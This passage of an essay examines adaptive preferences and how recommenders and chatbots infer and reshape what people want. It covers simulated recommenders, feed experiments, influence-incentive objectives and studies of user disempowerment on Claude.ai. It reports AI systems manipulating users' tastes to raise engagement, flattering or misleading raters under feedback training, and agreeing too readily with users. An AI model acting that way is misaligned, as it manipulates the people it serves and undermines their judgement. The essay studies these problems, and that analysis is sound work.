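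This suggests that most of the repetition came from lasting tastes. But "lasting" here means that a household's taste held throughout one year, so a taste that had adapted over the previous decade would count too. *Stochastic Potential Choices and Outcomes* (2026) adds that gradual changes in taste can also make choices persist. A statistical test may therefore show that stable taste is not the whole explanation without showing whether habit or changing taste accounts for the rest.

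If there are no early records, the robot could arrange a trial of the missing option, such as giving both villagers free tickets for a few months and seeing whether either of them goes to concerts once the tickets run out. Elster's view that adaptation is reversible suggests that the one who went off concerts may regain her old taste. Her first few evenings would be weak evidence, though, because she has to find out again which concerts she likes. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies how to infer the preferences of someone who is still learning to act on them. It proves that some methods are reliable and that in other cases no such guarantee is possible. A trial also can't prove that an old taste came back, because a villager who had never liked concerts might learn to.

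It would be easier for the robot to ask the villager. She may remember loving concerts, which it could never learn from watching her stay in. *Stochastic Potential Choices and Outcomes* mentions a more precise approach, which is to ask people how likely they would be to choose something. She might put her chance of going to a concert at 5% now and remember that it was once more like 80%. Her memory may be poor, and she may play down how much she used to care if she feels she missed out, but her answer is still a kind of evidence that her present choices don't provide.

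The robot could also look at people who never faced the restriction. If people of her age and background who live near a late bus often go to concerts, it is more likely that she would have gone too. But keen concertgoers may refuse to move to a village without a late bus. The villagers would then have cared less about concerts from the start, but the comparison would make it look as if they had adapted.

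### Real change and noise

Even a clear difference between a person's earlier and later answers may not mean that her preference changed. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues asked people which of two imaginary patients should get the only available kidney. The patients differed in features such as their number of dependent children, the years of life they stood to gain, and how much they used to drink. Participants judged 60 pairs in each of up to five sessions within about two weeks. Six of these pairs came up twice in every session, with the features and the patients reordered so that people would not recognise them.

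Among the 404 people who completed at least three sessions, answers to a repeated pair changed about 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the pair. Nobody had lost or gained an option in the meantime. People were least consistent about pairs they found hard, so carelessness alone does not explain the changes.

Keswani and colleagues also fitted a simple model to each person's answers in each session, to see whether the person weighed the features differently across sessions. They then split people at the median on both measures.

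| | Steady weighing of features | Changing weighing of features |
|---|---|---|
| **Steady answers** | 147 people | 49 people |
| **Changing answers** | 55 people | 153 people |

The 147 people who were steady on both measures came to rely more on the feature they considered most important. They may have been getting tired and taking a shortcut, or working out what they thought. An AI should probably ignore the change if they were tired and follow it if they had made up their minds, but the answers look the same in both cases. Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone can't show which explanation is right, and that researchers need to ask people for their reasons.

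The 153 people who changed on both measures were the hardest to predict. Each model was trained on one person's answers, and the error rate was 16 percentage points higher for this group than for the steadiest group. Predictions for this group also usually got worse as time passed after training. The study lasted only days and the patients were imaginary, so it cannot show how far people's moral views move over years.

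These figures matter to anyone who looks for adaptation by asking people twice. If 1,000 villagers each give an answer that doesn't match their settled view one time in ten, and a researcher asks them once before the late bus stops and once a year later, about 180 will give different answers even if nobody's taste has changed. Random slips go equally in both directions, so about 90 will seem to like concerts less and about 90 will seem to like them more. If 200 seem to like concerts less and only 80 seem to like them more, noise alone doesn't explain the difference. The researcher could then ask the same questions in a village that kept its bus, to rule out the possibility that concerts had become less popular everywhere.

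### Wants and errors

All these methods assume that the observer knows roughly how people's wants lead to their choices. The choice rule, for example, assumes that people pick better options more often than worse ones. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) ask what an observer who sees only a person's behaviour could learn without such an assumption. They split the person into a reward function, which represents her wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into behaviour and includes all her biases.

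Three very different accounts fit a villager who stays at home every night although the bus is running.

| What she wants | How she decides |
|---|---|
| Evenings at home | She does what she wants most |
| Concerts | She does what she wants least |
| Nothing in particular | She stays at home whatever she wants |

These accounts all predict her behaviour perfectly, and for any reward function, some planner would produce exactly what she does. This is a deeper problem than a mistaken option set, because an observer who knew all her options and watched her in every possible situation still could not tell which account was right. An AI that picked one and acted on it could not rule out a loss at least half as large as the worst possible loss.

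Preferring the simplest account that fits would not rule out the second and third accounts, even though they seem absurd. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an account. By this measure, the second account is about as simple as the first, because a programmer can turn one into the other by putting a minus sign in front of both the reward and the planner. The third is among the simplest accounts possible. A realistic account of a person would be much longer, because it would have to describe people's biases in detail. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for things, and the effect was apparently larger for chocolate than for wine.

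Armstrong and Mindermann prove that, given a reasonable programming language, simplicity can't separate a reward function from its opposite. They argue plausibly, but do not prove, that the realistic account is more complex. They do not think the situation is hopeless, because people often agree when they judge one another's wants and mistakes, and must therefore share some assumptions that go beyond what they observe. An AI would need such assumptions too. Armstrong and Mindermann call them normative because they include a view about what counts as reasonable behaviour.

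Adaptation makes these assumptions especially hard to choose. When the villager stops liking concerts, a developer could treat this as a change in what she wants and have the robot help her enjoy her evenings at home. Or the developer could treat it as a bias, like the effect of the social security numbers, and have the robot keep counting her as a concert lover. Elster's account of the fox favours treating it as a bias, while Bruckner would accept the new taste if she endorses it on reflection. The robot could learn from her history that her taste changed, but not which of these two accounts to follow.

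## Recommenders and assistants that change what users want

The peanut robot only watches the shopper. A recommender also decides what people see next, so it can change the tastes it is supposed to learn. The ticket service did this to the villager by accident when it stopped advertising concerts. A system built to keep people watching for months might change tastes systematically, because some are easier to satisfy than others. If a site has a thousand football videos and ten about beekeeping, a beekeeper who becomes a football fan will watch more.

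### A simulated audience

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) ran an early experiment on this with simulated users, because nobody can observe real users' tastes directly. Each user's taste was a direction, measured in degrees, and she valued an item more the more closely it matched that direction. She chose from each list using the same kind of partly random rule as the peanut shopper.

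Her taste then shifted, at every step, towards a more "convenient" one that would let her get more out of what she expected the site to show her, though she also gave weight to her present taste. This is close to adaptation in the broad sense. Carroll and colleagues built it into the experiment, borrowing from a model in economics, so the experiment can show what a recommender might do to people who adapt to their feeds, but not that people do adapt.

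All the users started with tastes near 130 degrees. The experimenters made users choose less randomly when their tastes were near 80 or 270 degrees, so a recommender could get more engagement from users with those tastes. They then trained a myopic recommender, which picked whatever would get the most engagement at the next step, and a long-horizon one, trained with reinforcement learning to maximise engagement over all the steps.

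Neither recommender was instructed to change users' tastes, but the long-horizon one drove them into one small region. The myopic one pushed them the same way, but less strongly.

### Natural shifts and the price of protecting them

People's tastes also change without a recommender, so Carroll and colleagues needed a baseline for these shifts. The ideal baseline would be how tastes would develop if users could see and take in everything on the site. As a rough substitute, they used a recommender that picks items at random, and called the resulting changes natural preference shifts. Under the random recommender, tastes stayed more spread out and drifted towards the opposite region.

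They then scored the items users chose by the tastes users had at the time, by their initial tastes, and by the tastes they would have had with random recommendations. Finally, they trained new recommenders to maximise all three scores together, which penalises a system for leading users to choose items they would not have liked with their initial tastes or with the tastes random recommendations would have given them. The table gives the averages over 1,000 simulated users. The sums differ slightly from the columns because of rounding.

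| Items scored by | Myopic | Long-horizon | Myopic with penalty | Long-horizon with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tastes at the time | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
| Initial tastes | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
| Natural tastes | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |
| Sum | 9.69 | 6.33 | 12.90 | 16.05 |

Without a penalty, the long-horizon recommender scored best when judged by users' final tastes and worst by the other two standards. Its users were engaged, but the items it recommended were worth nothing by their initial tastes. The penalty raised its summed score from 6.33 to 16.05 and cut engagement by about 30%, from 7.49 to 5.28. Carroll and colleagues describe this loss as slight, but a company that earns money from engagement might disagree. The higher summed score is unsurprising, since the penalised system was trained to maximise it.

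These figures come from recommenders trained directly on the simulated users. A real company could not see its users' tastes, so Carroll and colleagues also trained a neural network to infer them from records of lists and choices, then trained recommenders on that network. Scored by the users' true tastes, the long-horizon recommender trained this way reached 15.52 with the penalty and 3.36 without it. Scored by the network, it reached 15.15 and 7.17. The network overestimated the unpenalised system's score but still ranked the two correctly.

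That is encouraging, but the network relied on a known rule for how tastes lead to choices, and real users are more complicated. The experimenters also acknowledge that they designed the simulation so that a long-horizon system would gain from changing people's tastes, and such a system may not gain from this on every real site.

A random feed can also influence users. If a site has ten celebrity videos for every documentary, random recommendations will mostly be celebrity videos.

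### Evidence from real feeds

In *Hate in the Time of Algorithms*, Kalra (2025) describes an experiment with 8 million users of an Indian platform similar to TikTok, in which a randomly chosen group got random posts instead of the usual ranked feed. Kalra reports that this group's exposure to "toxic" posts fell by 27%, mainly because users with a strong interest in such posts spent less time on the platform. When those users did see toxic posts, they engaged with them more than before.

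So the ranking algorithm was showing these users content they already liked, and they didn't stop liking it as soon as they saw less of it. The experiment can't rule out that the algorithm helped create this taste earlier. The result also shows a practical problem with using random feeds as a baseline, since they drive some people away.

An experiment on X, formerly Twitter, found a change that persisted after its cause was removed. For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned American users to either the algorithmic feed or the chronological one, which shows posts from accounts a user follows, newest first. They paid the users to stay on the assigned feed for about seven weeks in 2023. At the start, 76% were using the algorithmic feed and 24% the chronological one. The study was completed by 4,965 people.

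Among people who had been using the chronological feed, those who switched to the algorithm became more conservative on several questions. They were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues important to Republicans, such as immigration and crime, and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president positively. On an index of all the questions about policy and current events, they moved 0.12 standard deviations. Their party allegiance did not change detectably. Among people who had been using the algorithm, switching it off had no comparable effect.

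Gauthier and colleagues suggest that the asymmetry arose because the algorithm promoted conservative posts, users began to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after the algorithm was turned off. If that is right, the new opinions may have lasted without being settled, because the users' surroundings had not changed back either. Elster's check was to send the farm labourer back to the farm to see whether his old taste returned. Applying it here would also require restoring each user's old list of accounts. The two groups also differed from the start, since one had chosen to avoid the default feed, which could account for some of the asymmetry.

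Other experiments have changed the ranking itself. The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility* describes one with 1,256 American users of X during the 2024 election campaign. Seeing fewer posts hostile to democracy or the other party made people feel less negative about that party, and seeing more had the opposite effect. The change was about as large as the United States usually sees in three years. Stafford, in *Another algorithm is possible*, describes a six-month test of several alternative rankings. All of them reduced this kind of hostility, but only two of the reductions were statistically significant, and the largest reduction was 0.044 standard deviations.

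Recommenders can also influence what people say about their tastes. *You Know What You Will Like* (2026) cites research showing that when a site displays its prediction of a user's rating, the rating moves towards the prediction. Someone who would have given a film three stars may give it three and a half after seeing that the site predicted four, even if her enjoyment of the film hasn't changed. The program will then count its prediction as nearly right.

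These studies are strong evidence that feeds change their users. But they measure mostly opinions, feelings and engagement, and none of them compares a long-horizon recommender with a myopic one, so they do not test the simulation's main prediction, that planning further ahead makes a recommender shift people towards tastes that are easier to satisfy.

### Which preferences matter for welfare

If a real recommender produced the figures in the second column of the table above, its owner could cite its score of 7.49 and claim that it satisfies users' preferences better than any of the others. But it scores −0.08 by the tastes users had before using it, so a critic could claim that it satisfies their preferences worst.

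Khosrowi and Beck (2026), in *Like It or Not*, argue that research on recommenders has no coherent way to settle such a dispute. Researchers commonly describe a recommender as a system that estimates people's preferences and uses the estimates to show them items that are good for them. This justifies recommenders by their effect on welfare, measured by how well people's preferences are satisfied. To justify recommenders this way, researchers need to explain how choices relate to preferences and which preferences make people better off when satisfied. According to Khosrowi and Beck, most of the research explains neither and relies instead on old economic theories that decades of work in behavioural science and philosophy have contradicted. They doubt that the information recommenders collect is about the preferences that matter for welfare, and they call for researchers from several disciplines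 to work out a better foundation.

A developer could consistently reply that a recommender is only a convenience, like a shop window, and needs no theory of welfare, but would then have to give up the claim that high engagement shows that users are well served.

Another reply is to measure something better than clicks. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* describes an experiment with 806 Twitter users, designed to separate what people engage with from what they prefer on reflection. This helps with impulsive clicks but less with changed tastes, because a user whose feed has turned her into a football fan may say after careful thought that she wants football.

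*Recommended Selves* (Brown, 2025) argues that recommendation algorithms can influence who people are as well as what they do. If that is right, the difficulty is greater, because the developer has to decide which version of the user the system should serve.

### Bob and the conspiracy videos

In 2024 Carroll, Dragan and Russell took up this question with two new co-authors in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. The paper begins with Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. She then changes her mind and tells it to forget all that and order fast food. An assistant trained to maximise her future satisfaction might bring about such a change itself, by soothing her worries about her health until she was happy to eat badly.

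The usual mathematical model of such a system has a set of situations, a set of actions, rules for how actions change the situation, and one reward function. The 2024 model has a reward function for each state of mind the person could be in. The AI's actions can change the person's state of mind, which includes beliefs and moods as well as preferences because current methods for learning reward functions do not separate them.

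In the paper's main example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy videos or leave him alone. The videos turn him into a conspiracy theorist, and he returns to his old self if they stop. Bob rates the AI's behaviour very differently in the two states.

| Bob's state of mind | AI leaves him alone | AI shows him conspiracy videos |
|---|---|---|
| His original one | 10 | −100 |
| Conspiracy theorist | −100 | 100 |

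Suppose each step lasts a day and we add up the ratings Bob gives at the time. Leaving him alone for three days scores 30. Showing him videos for three days scores −100 on the first day, while he still objects, and 100 on each of the next two, for a total of 100. Over two days, the videos score 0 and leaving him alone scores 20. A system that maximises this total will therefore change what Bob wants if it plans at least three days ahead.

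The paper calls this an influence incentive. An objective has one if every plan that scores best by it makes the person's ratings develop differently than they would have if the AI had done nothing. The paper also proves a more general result for simple cases in which a change in ratings is permanent. If the change would make the person's long-run average rating higher than it could be otherwise, a system that maximizes the sum of the ratings at each moment will cause the change, as long as it plans far enough ahead.

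Planning less far ahead does not reliably solve the problem. A system that considers only immediate clicks will use misleading headlines, even though they can leave readers disillusioned later. Planning further ahead takes that later reaction into account, and YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid this kind of clickbait.

### Eight objectives

If adding up momentary ratings is the wrong objective, perhaps another one is right. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* compares eight.

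| Objective | What the system aims for |
|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The highest total when the user's ratings at each moment judge that moment |
| Final reward | The highest total when the ratings the user has at the end judge everything |
| Initial reward | The highest total when the ratings the user had at the start judge everything |
| Natural shifts reward | The highest total when each moment is judged by the ratings the user would have had then if the AI had done nothing |
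| Constrained real-time reward | The highest real-time total among plans that leave the user's ratings to develop as they would have without the AI |
| Myopic reward | The highest rating for the next step alone, by the user's present ratings |
| Privileged reward | The highest total by one set of ratings that the designer has picked as the right one |
| ParetoUD | A plan that does at least as well as doing nothing by every set of ratings the user could come to have. Among such plans, it must be impossible to do better by one set without doing worse by another |

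"UD" stands for unambiguous desirability. Several of the eight resemble existing practice. Recommenders trained by reinforcement learning on clicks come close to real-time reward. Reinforcement learning from human feedback resembles final reward, because people judge an answer after reading it, when it may already have flattered or misled them. The penalty in the 2022 experiment combined initial reward and natural shifts reward with real-time reward.

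Under initial reward, a system gains nothing from changing Bob's ratings, because it never consults the later ones. But it can cause lock-in, the fixing of a person's preferences as they stood at one moment. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his ratings, it will keep showing him conspiracy videos. If he recovers, it will convert him again, because it is still rewarded according to his initial ratings. Asking Bob again from time to time may not help, because if he is still watching the videos, he will ask for more.

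Optimizing a person's initial reward can also change them. The paper adapts an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit about a man whose greatest ambition is to be a poet, though a poet's life would make him miserable. Judged by that ambition, the best plan is to push him into poetry and keep him there, even after he has come to hate it.

The paper finds problems with all eight objectives and gives a reason to think that no formula could do better. In one example, Diana is lying on the sofa, scrolling through her phone, and does not want her AI trainer to bother her. If it nudges her into exercising, she will be glad and will want it to nudge her whenever she is tired. The paper gives Diana exactly the same numbers as Bob, so a formula that uses only the numbers must treat them alike. Yet most people would want the AI to leave Bob alone, and many would want it to nudge Diana. These judgments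 differ because of what we think about exercise and conspiracy theories, or perhaps because of what Diana and Bob would each say about being influenced.

### A service that drops an option

The following example, which is not from the paper and uses invented figures, shows how the eight objectives deal with adaptation. In each period, a television service supplies Karim with either documentaries (A) or quiz shows (B). It has always supplied A, and will continue to do so if its AI does nothing. Karim rates A 7 and B 4. After a period without A, he rates A 2 and B 8. After a period with A, his ratings return to 7 and 4.

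Suppose the AI plans five periods ahead. If it keeps A, Karim rates A 7 in every period, for a total of 35. If it drops A, he rates B 4 in the first period, before he has adapted, and 8 in each of the other four, for a total of 36. The table shows each plan's score on each objective, with Karim's old ratings as the privileged ones.

| Objective | Keep A | Drop A | Best plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | 35 | 36 | Drop A |
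| Final | 35 | 40 | Drop A |
| Initial | 35 | 20 | Keep A |
| Natural shifts | 35 | 20 | Keep A |
| Constrained real-time | 35 | Not allowed | Keep A |
| Myopic (next period only) | 7 | 4 | Keep A |
| Privileged | 35 | 20 | Keep A |
| ParetoUD, by old ratings | 35 | 20 | Keep A |
| ParetoUD, by adapted ratings | 10 | 40 | Keep A |

ParetoUD needs two rows because a plan has to pass under both sets of ratings. Dropping A would do very well under Karim's adapted ratings, but it fails under his old ones. Plans that mix A and B do no better on any of the objectives.

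Under real-time reward, keeping A for n periods scores 7n and dropping it scores 8n − 4. The two are equal at four periods, so dropping A scores higher only if the AI plans at least five periods ahead. Under final reward, dropping A scores higher even over a single period, because Karim will look back on that period with his adapted ratings and give it an 8.

The other six objectives protect Karim. If Bob's original state of mind is privileged, the objectives divide the same way over him. Real-time reward over three or more days and final reward favour the videos, and the other six favour leaving him alone.

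### A user who had already adapted

Lena had the same ratings as Karim until her local broadcaster stopped showing documentaries, years before the service had an AI. She now rates A at 2 and B at 8, and B will continue if the AI does nothing. If the AI supplies A, she will rate the first period at 2, and then her old ratings will return and she will rate A at 7.

| Objective | Continue with B | Supply A | Best plan |
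|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | 40 | 30 | Continue with B |
| Final | 40 | 35 | Continue with B |
| Initial | 40 | 10 | Continue with B |
| Natural shifts | 40 | 10 | Continue with B |
| Constrained real-time | 40 | Not allowed | Continue with B |
| Myopic (next period only) | 8 | 2 | Continue with B |
| Privileged | 20 | 35 | Supply A |
| ParetoUD, by old ratings | 20 | 35 | Continue with B |
| ParetoUD, by adapted ratings | 40 | 10 | Continue with B |

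Only the objective that privileges the old ratings restores Lena's taste for documentaries. The other five objectives that protected Karim's taste do not, because they protect the ratings the AI finds or those that would develop without it. The world had already changed Lena's ratings before then. Most safeguards against adaptation caused by an AI therefore also preserve adaptation that came earlier.

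The initial, natural shifts, constrained, myopic and ParetoUD objectives all leave Lena with B as long as she now rates B above A, whatever the exact figures. The results for real-time and final reward depend more on the figures. If Lena rated B only 6, a system that maximised real-time reward would restore A if it planned at least six periods ahead, and restoring A would give the higher final reward over any number of periods. So the two objectives that were dangerous for Karim could help Lena, but only if she is less content now than she would be with her old taste. They would not help someone like Sen's farm worker, whose adaptation has left her content.

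The result depends on what counts as doing nothing. Suppose the designers decide that the proper baseline for Lena is a world in which documentaries are available, and treat B as an intervention. The constrained objective and ParetoUD then favour A from the start, and natural shifts reward favours one period of B followed by A. But the designers would have chosen that baseline because they thought Lena should have had documentaries all along, which is the same kind of judgement that privileged reward requires, though harder to notice.

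Lena's old ratings also don't obviously deserve the privilege. Von Weizsäcker would class her with the people who prefer whichever basket they are used to, so her tastes alone don't show that A is better. Ruth, who came to prefer her choir to the hills, has a similar history, and a program that privileged Ruth's old ratings would keep offering her the robotic walking frame. One could defend restoring Lena's documentaries because they would teach her things she needs to know, or because the broadcaster had no right to take them away, but the numbers don't measure either of these.

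Proposals that tell a recommender to hold back when it is unsure have a similar effect. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) argues that if a suggestion may well leave a user worse off, the system should either let her choose for herself or suggest something safer. This is sensible for someone with a free choice of restaurants. But Lena, left to herself, would keep watching quiz shows, and a documentary she now rates 2 would never look like the safer suggestion.

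### Offering A as a free extra

The service could avoid choosing for Lena by still supplying B and adding A at no cost, so she can watch whichever she likes. This looks like an improvement by anyone's standards. Whether the eight objectives allow it depends on what she does with the offer.

| What happens | Total by ratings at the time | Total by adapted ratings | Total by old ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
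| No offer | 40 | 40 | 20 |
| Lena ignores A | 40 | 40 | 20 |
| Lena tries A at once, regains her old taste and keeps watching A | 30 | 10 | 35 |
| Lena watches B for one period, but having A available brings her old taste back, and she then watches A | 36 | 16 | 32 |

If Lena ignores A, the offer changes none of the totals. By every objective except privileged reward, making the offer is then as good as not making it. By privileged reward, the offer is not enough, because supplying only A would score 35.

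If Lena tries A and regains her old taste, the offer is a mistake under every objective except privileged reward. It fails ParetoUD because her adapted ratings give it 10 instead of 40. The results in the last row are much the same, except that myopic reward is indifferent because Lena still watches a quiz show in the next period and the objective doesn't count anything after that. The free extra therefore doesn't avoid the problem, because most of these safeguards rule it out when it would bring back her old taste, even though they permit it when it would make no difference to her.

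That seems the wrong answer, because in the last two rows Lena keeps choosing documentaries while quiz shows are still available. The objectives miss this because they score only what she watches, not whether she can choose. *From Engagement to Empowerment* (2026) proposes the capability approach as a foundation for recommenders, which would make people's real opportunities matter in their own right. A designer could try to account for this by adding points for each period in which Lena has both options. But for the offer to pass ParetoUD when she tries A at once, the bonus would have to be at least 6 points a period, to offset the 30 points she loses by her adapted ratings. The designer would have to decide that a choice is worth that much, because nothing in Lena's ratings shows it.

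A service willing to offer A would also have to offer it in a way that lets users find out whether they like it. *How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried* (2026) argues that people discover their preferences only if their experiences vary in the right ways. If the only documentaries Lena gets are long ones about war, shown late at night, she can't tell whether she dislikes documentaries, war or staying up. She would learn more from documentaries of varied subjects and lengths, shown at different times, and the service could arrange that without knowing her true tastes.

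The service could also first ask Lena to predict her rating. *You Know What You Will Like* finds that people predict their own film ratings better than recommender systems do, which is a good reason to ask most users. But Lena would be predicting from her adapted taste, and participants in Sjåstad's experiments underestimated how much they would enjoy a success that had seemed out of reach. If she predicts a 2 for the first documentary, she will be right, but the service will have learned nothing about how she would rate the second.

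## Chatbot users who hand over their judgement

A recommender influences people through what it shows them, but a chatbot can also tell a user that her boyfriend is manipulative, advise her to leave him, and write the message that ends the relationship. Sharma and colleagues looked for cases like this in 1.5 million conversations on Claude.ai, Claude's consumer service, between 12 and 19 December 2025.

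They call a person situationally disempowered to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements don't reflect her own values, or her actions go against those values. In their example, a man is deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. A chatbot might convince him that the forest is only scrubland. It might pressure him, without his noticing, to put economic needs above the environment. Or he might be short of time and ask it to write his public comment, which then doesn't express what he thinks.

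A transcript rarely reveals what someone's values are, so Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for disempowerment, which they divided into three kinds.

| Potential for | What happens | A severe case |
|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | The chatbot could lead the user to false beliefs | It confirms her delusion about a government plot |
| Value judgement distortion | She hands over moral judgements | She says she trusts only its ethical guidance |
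| Action distortion | She hands over decisions or actions that depend on her values | She does this with many decisions, in several parts of her life |

Language models read the conversations to protect users' privacy. Claude Haiku 4.5 discarded the irrelevant ones, such as purely technical requests, and Claude Opus 4.5 rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. On a test set that people had also rated, more than 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of theirs. Agreement within one level is a fairly loose standard on a four-level scale, so the rates are best read as rough estimates.

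### Mostly in personal conversations

Severe potential for reality distortion appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The other two kinds were rarer, but each appeared in more than one in 10,000. These rates are low, but a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential for reality distortion.

About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, as did about 5% of those on health and on society and culture. The rate was below 1% for software development, which accounted for about 40% of all conversations.

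Users usually asked Claude for what it gave them, such as a judgement on whether they were in the wrong or a reply to a text, and they seldom objected to the answer. Claude more often risked distorting a user's view of reality by agreeing too readily than by inventing facts. It most often took over a user's actions by writing a complete script. Some users came back for the next line dozens of times in one conversation, and Claude told them how many hours to wait before sending it.

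Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that the potential had become real. In 0.048% of conversations, users seemed to have adopted false beliefs, and in 0.018% they had acted against their own values. Some had sent a message that Claude drafted and immediately regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". The December sample contained no confirmed case of a distorted value judgement. But Sharma and colleagues could recognise such a case only if the user said something revealing in the same conversation, so they think their figures are probably too low.

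### Thumbs up

Sharma and colleagues analysed more than 500,000 Claude conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. The share with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment rose over the period, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%.

It is unclear why the share rose. Personal topics became more common, but the share also rose within those topics. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 shortly before the sharpest rise, but the increase was spread over months. Users may have grown more willing to confide in Claude. Or Claude may have made fewer basic mistakes, so fewer people rated it to complain about them, and personal conversations made up more of the remaining rated conversations.

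For anyone who wants to learn from feedback, the most important result is that conversations with moderate or severe potential got a higher proportion of thumbs up than average. This was true of all three kinds and similar across topics. Conversations in which users had apparently adopted false beliefs were also rated above average, since someone who now believes in a conspiracy has no reason to mark Claude down for it. Conversations in which users had made distorted value judgements or taken distorted actions got much lower ratings, probably because many of these users had expressed regret. (The rated sample evidently included some distorted value judgements, although the December one did not.)

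A developer who rewarded a chatbot for such ratings could therefore create an influence incentive, as in the case of Bob and the conspiracy videos. But the ratings don't prove that users prefer to be disempowered. Each rating covers a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same user would have rated a more cautious answer. People who want reassurance may also tend to give higher ratings in general.

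Sharma and colleagues also suggest that the ratings may reflect a robust human desire to defer. Many people are glad to let a doctor or an older sister decide things for them, and would still be glad ten years later. If a user has a settled wish to defer, her thumbs up accurately reflects what she wants, and a developer who discounted it would be overruling her.

### Thirty-two answers to choose from

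Developers usually train chatbots on the scores of a preference model, and only indirectly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Sharma and colleagues therefore tested whether a preference model would favour disempowering answers. The model was the size of Claude Sonnet 4.5, and Anthropic had trained it to be helpful, honest and harmless.

They had Claude Opus 4.5 write 3,600 conversations that invited disempowering answers, for example by ending with a user who asks what to do. They then told a model to give disempowering answers and kept the 360 conversations in which it most often did. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 32 ordinary answers to each of these, and Opus 4.5 judged which were disempowering. The preference model then selected the answer it scored highest from a varying number of these answers, up to all 32. The more answers there are to choose from, the more the model's scoring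 determines the result.

Suppose half of all answers are disempowering. The table shows how often three imaginary preference models would pick one.

| Answers to choose from | Always avoids them | Doesn't care | Always prefers them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 25% | 50% | 75% |
| 4 | 6% | 50% | 94% |

The real preference model behaved most like the one in the middle. As it chose from more answers, the rate of disempowering answers did not change substantially. This is better than the thumbs ratings alone would suggest, but it means training on this model's scores would do little to reduce such answers.

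The test used artificial prompts and a noisy grader, which sometimes treated two answers with the same advice differently because one added "but you know best". This noise could hide a weak preference in either direction.

### Four people who stopped calling their friends

None of this shows that users' preferences have adapted to a constraint. Sharma and colleagues deliberately leave constraints out of their definition, so a study built on it does not measure whether people have lost any options. Even a prisoner can be situationally empowered under this definition, as long as he understands his situation and acts on his own values.

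To see why that matters, suppose four women now take all their personal problems to a chatbot and none to their friends.

| | What happened | Did her options shrink? | Did her ranking change? | What it is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | She never liked confiding in friends, and the chatbot is convenient | No | No | Ordinary reliance |
| Beth | The chatbot told her that her friends were toxic, and she believed it | No | Yes | Persuasion |
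| Carol | She moved to a town where she knew nobody, and after a year she preferred the chatbot to people | Yes, because of the move | Yes | Adaptation to a constraint that AI did not make |
| Dina | She spent so many evenings with the chatbot that her friends gave up on her, and then she stopped missing them | Yes, because of the chatbot | Yes | Adaptation to a constraint that AI helped to make |

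Most of the conversations that Sharma and colleagues describe sound like Ana's or Beth's. A man who has Claude script his texts can still write his own. A woman who accepts that her partner is a narcissist has changed a belief, as La Fontaine's fox did when he said the grapes were too green.

Some users may be more like Carol or Dina. Sharma and colleagues examined 3,850 conversations with signs of moderate or severe reliance on Claude. In about a quarter of them, the user had no working support from other people, because friends and family were absent or estranged, or the user had rejected them. Most of the others had some support, but with gaps. Researchers would have to follow people over time to distinguish Carol from Dina, because they can't tell from a single transcript whether the support disappeared before or after the user turned to Claude.

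### A month of conversations

*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang et al., 2026) reports a study with OpenAI in which 981 people talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned participants to discuss personal topics, non-personal topics or whatever they liked. Before and after the 28 days, the researchers asked participants whether they would choose an AI to discuss personal issues with and, separately, whether they would choose a human.

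| Topics | Would choose AI, before and after | Would choose a human, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% → 43.2% | 82.6% → 72.3% |
| Any | 24.9% → 34.4% | 80.5% → 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% → 19.0% | 83.1% → 81.6% |
| Everyone | 25.4% → 31.9% | 82.1% → 76.5% |

Because the topics were assigned at random, this is good evidence that personal conversations with a chatbot change what people say they want. It suggests that the participants' rankings changed, as Beth's did, but not that their options shrank, as Dina's did. As far as anyone knows, they had as many friends at the end of the month as at the start. Their answers may also differ from what they would do on a bad evening.

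Two shorter experiments suggest one reason for the change. People chose whether to discuss an emotional experience with an AI or a stranger, and the researchers then randomly assigned them to a five-minute chat with one or the other. Afterwards, 70.1% of those who had talked to the AI wanted an AI next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a stranger. People who had asked for a human came away with a much higher opinion of the AI's emotional support. They now rated it as highly as people who had asked for an AI had expected to rate it before the chat.

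This looks like what Elster calls learning, since they tried something and found it better than they had expected. They may not have learned much about their friends, though, because the human in these experiments was always a stranger. Their experience also doesn't show that the AI gave them better support. Among people who had wanted a human, those who got the AI rated it no more empathic or enjoyable than those who got a human rated the stranger.

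Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* that the change could reinforce itself. Someone who confides in a chatbot puts less into her friendships and gets less practice at them, so going back to people becomes harder. Ana could turn into Dina this way. In the fable, the fox's options shrank first and his taste followed. Here a change in taste would shrink the options, and any further loss of interest in friends could then be adaptation. The argument is plausible, but the essay has no data on whether anyone's friendships lapse.

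### Wanting more and liking less

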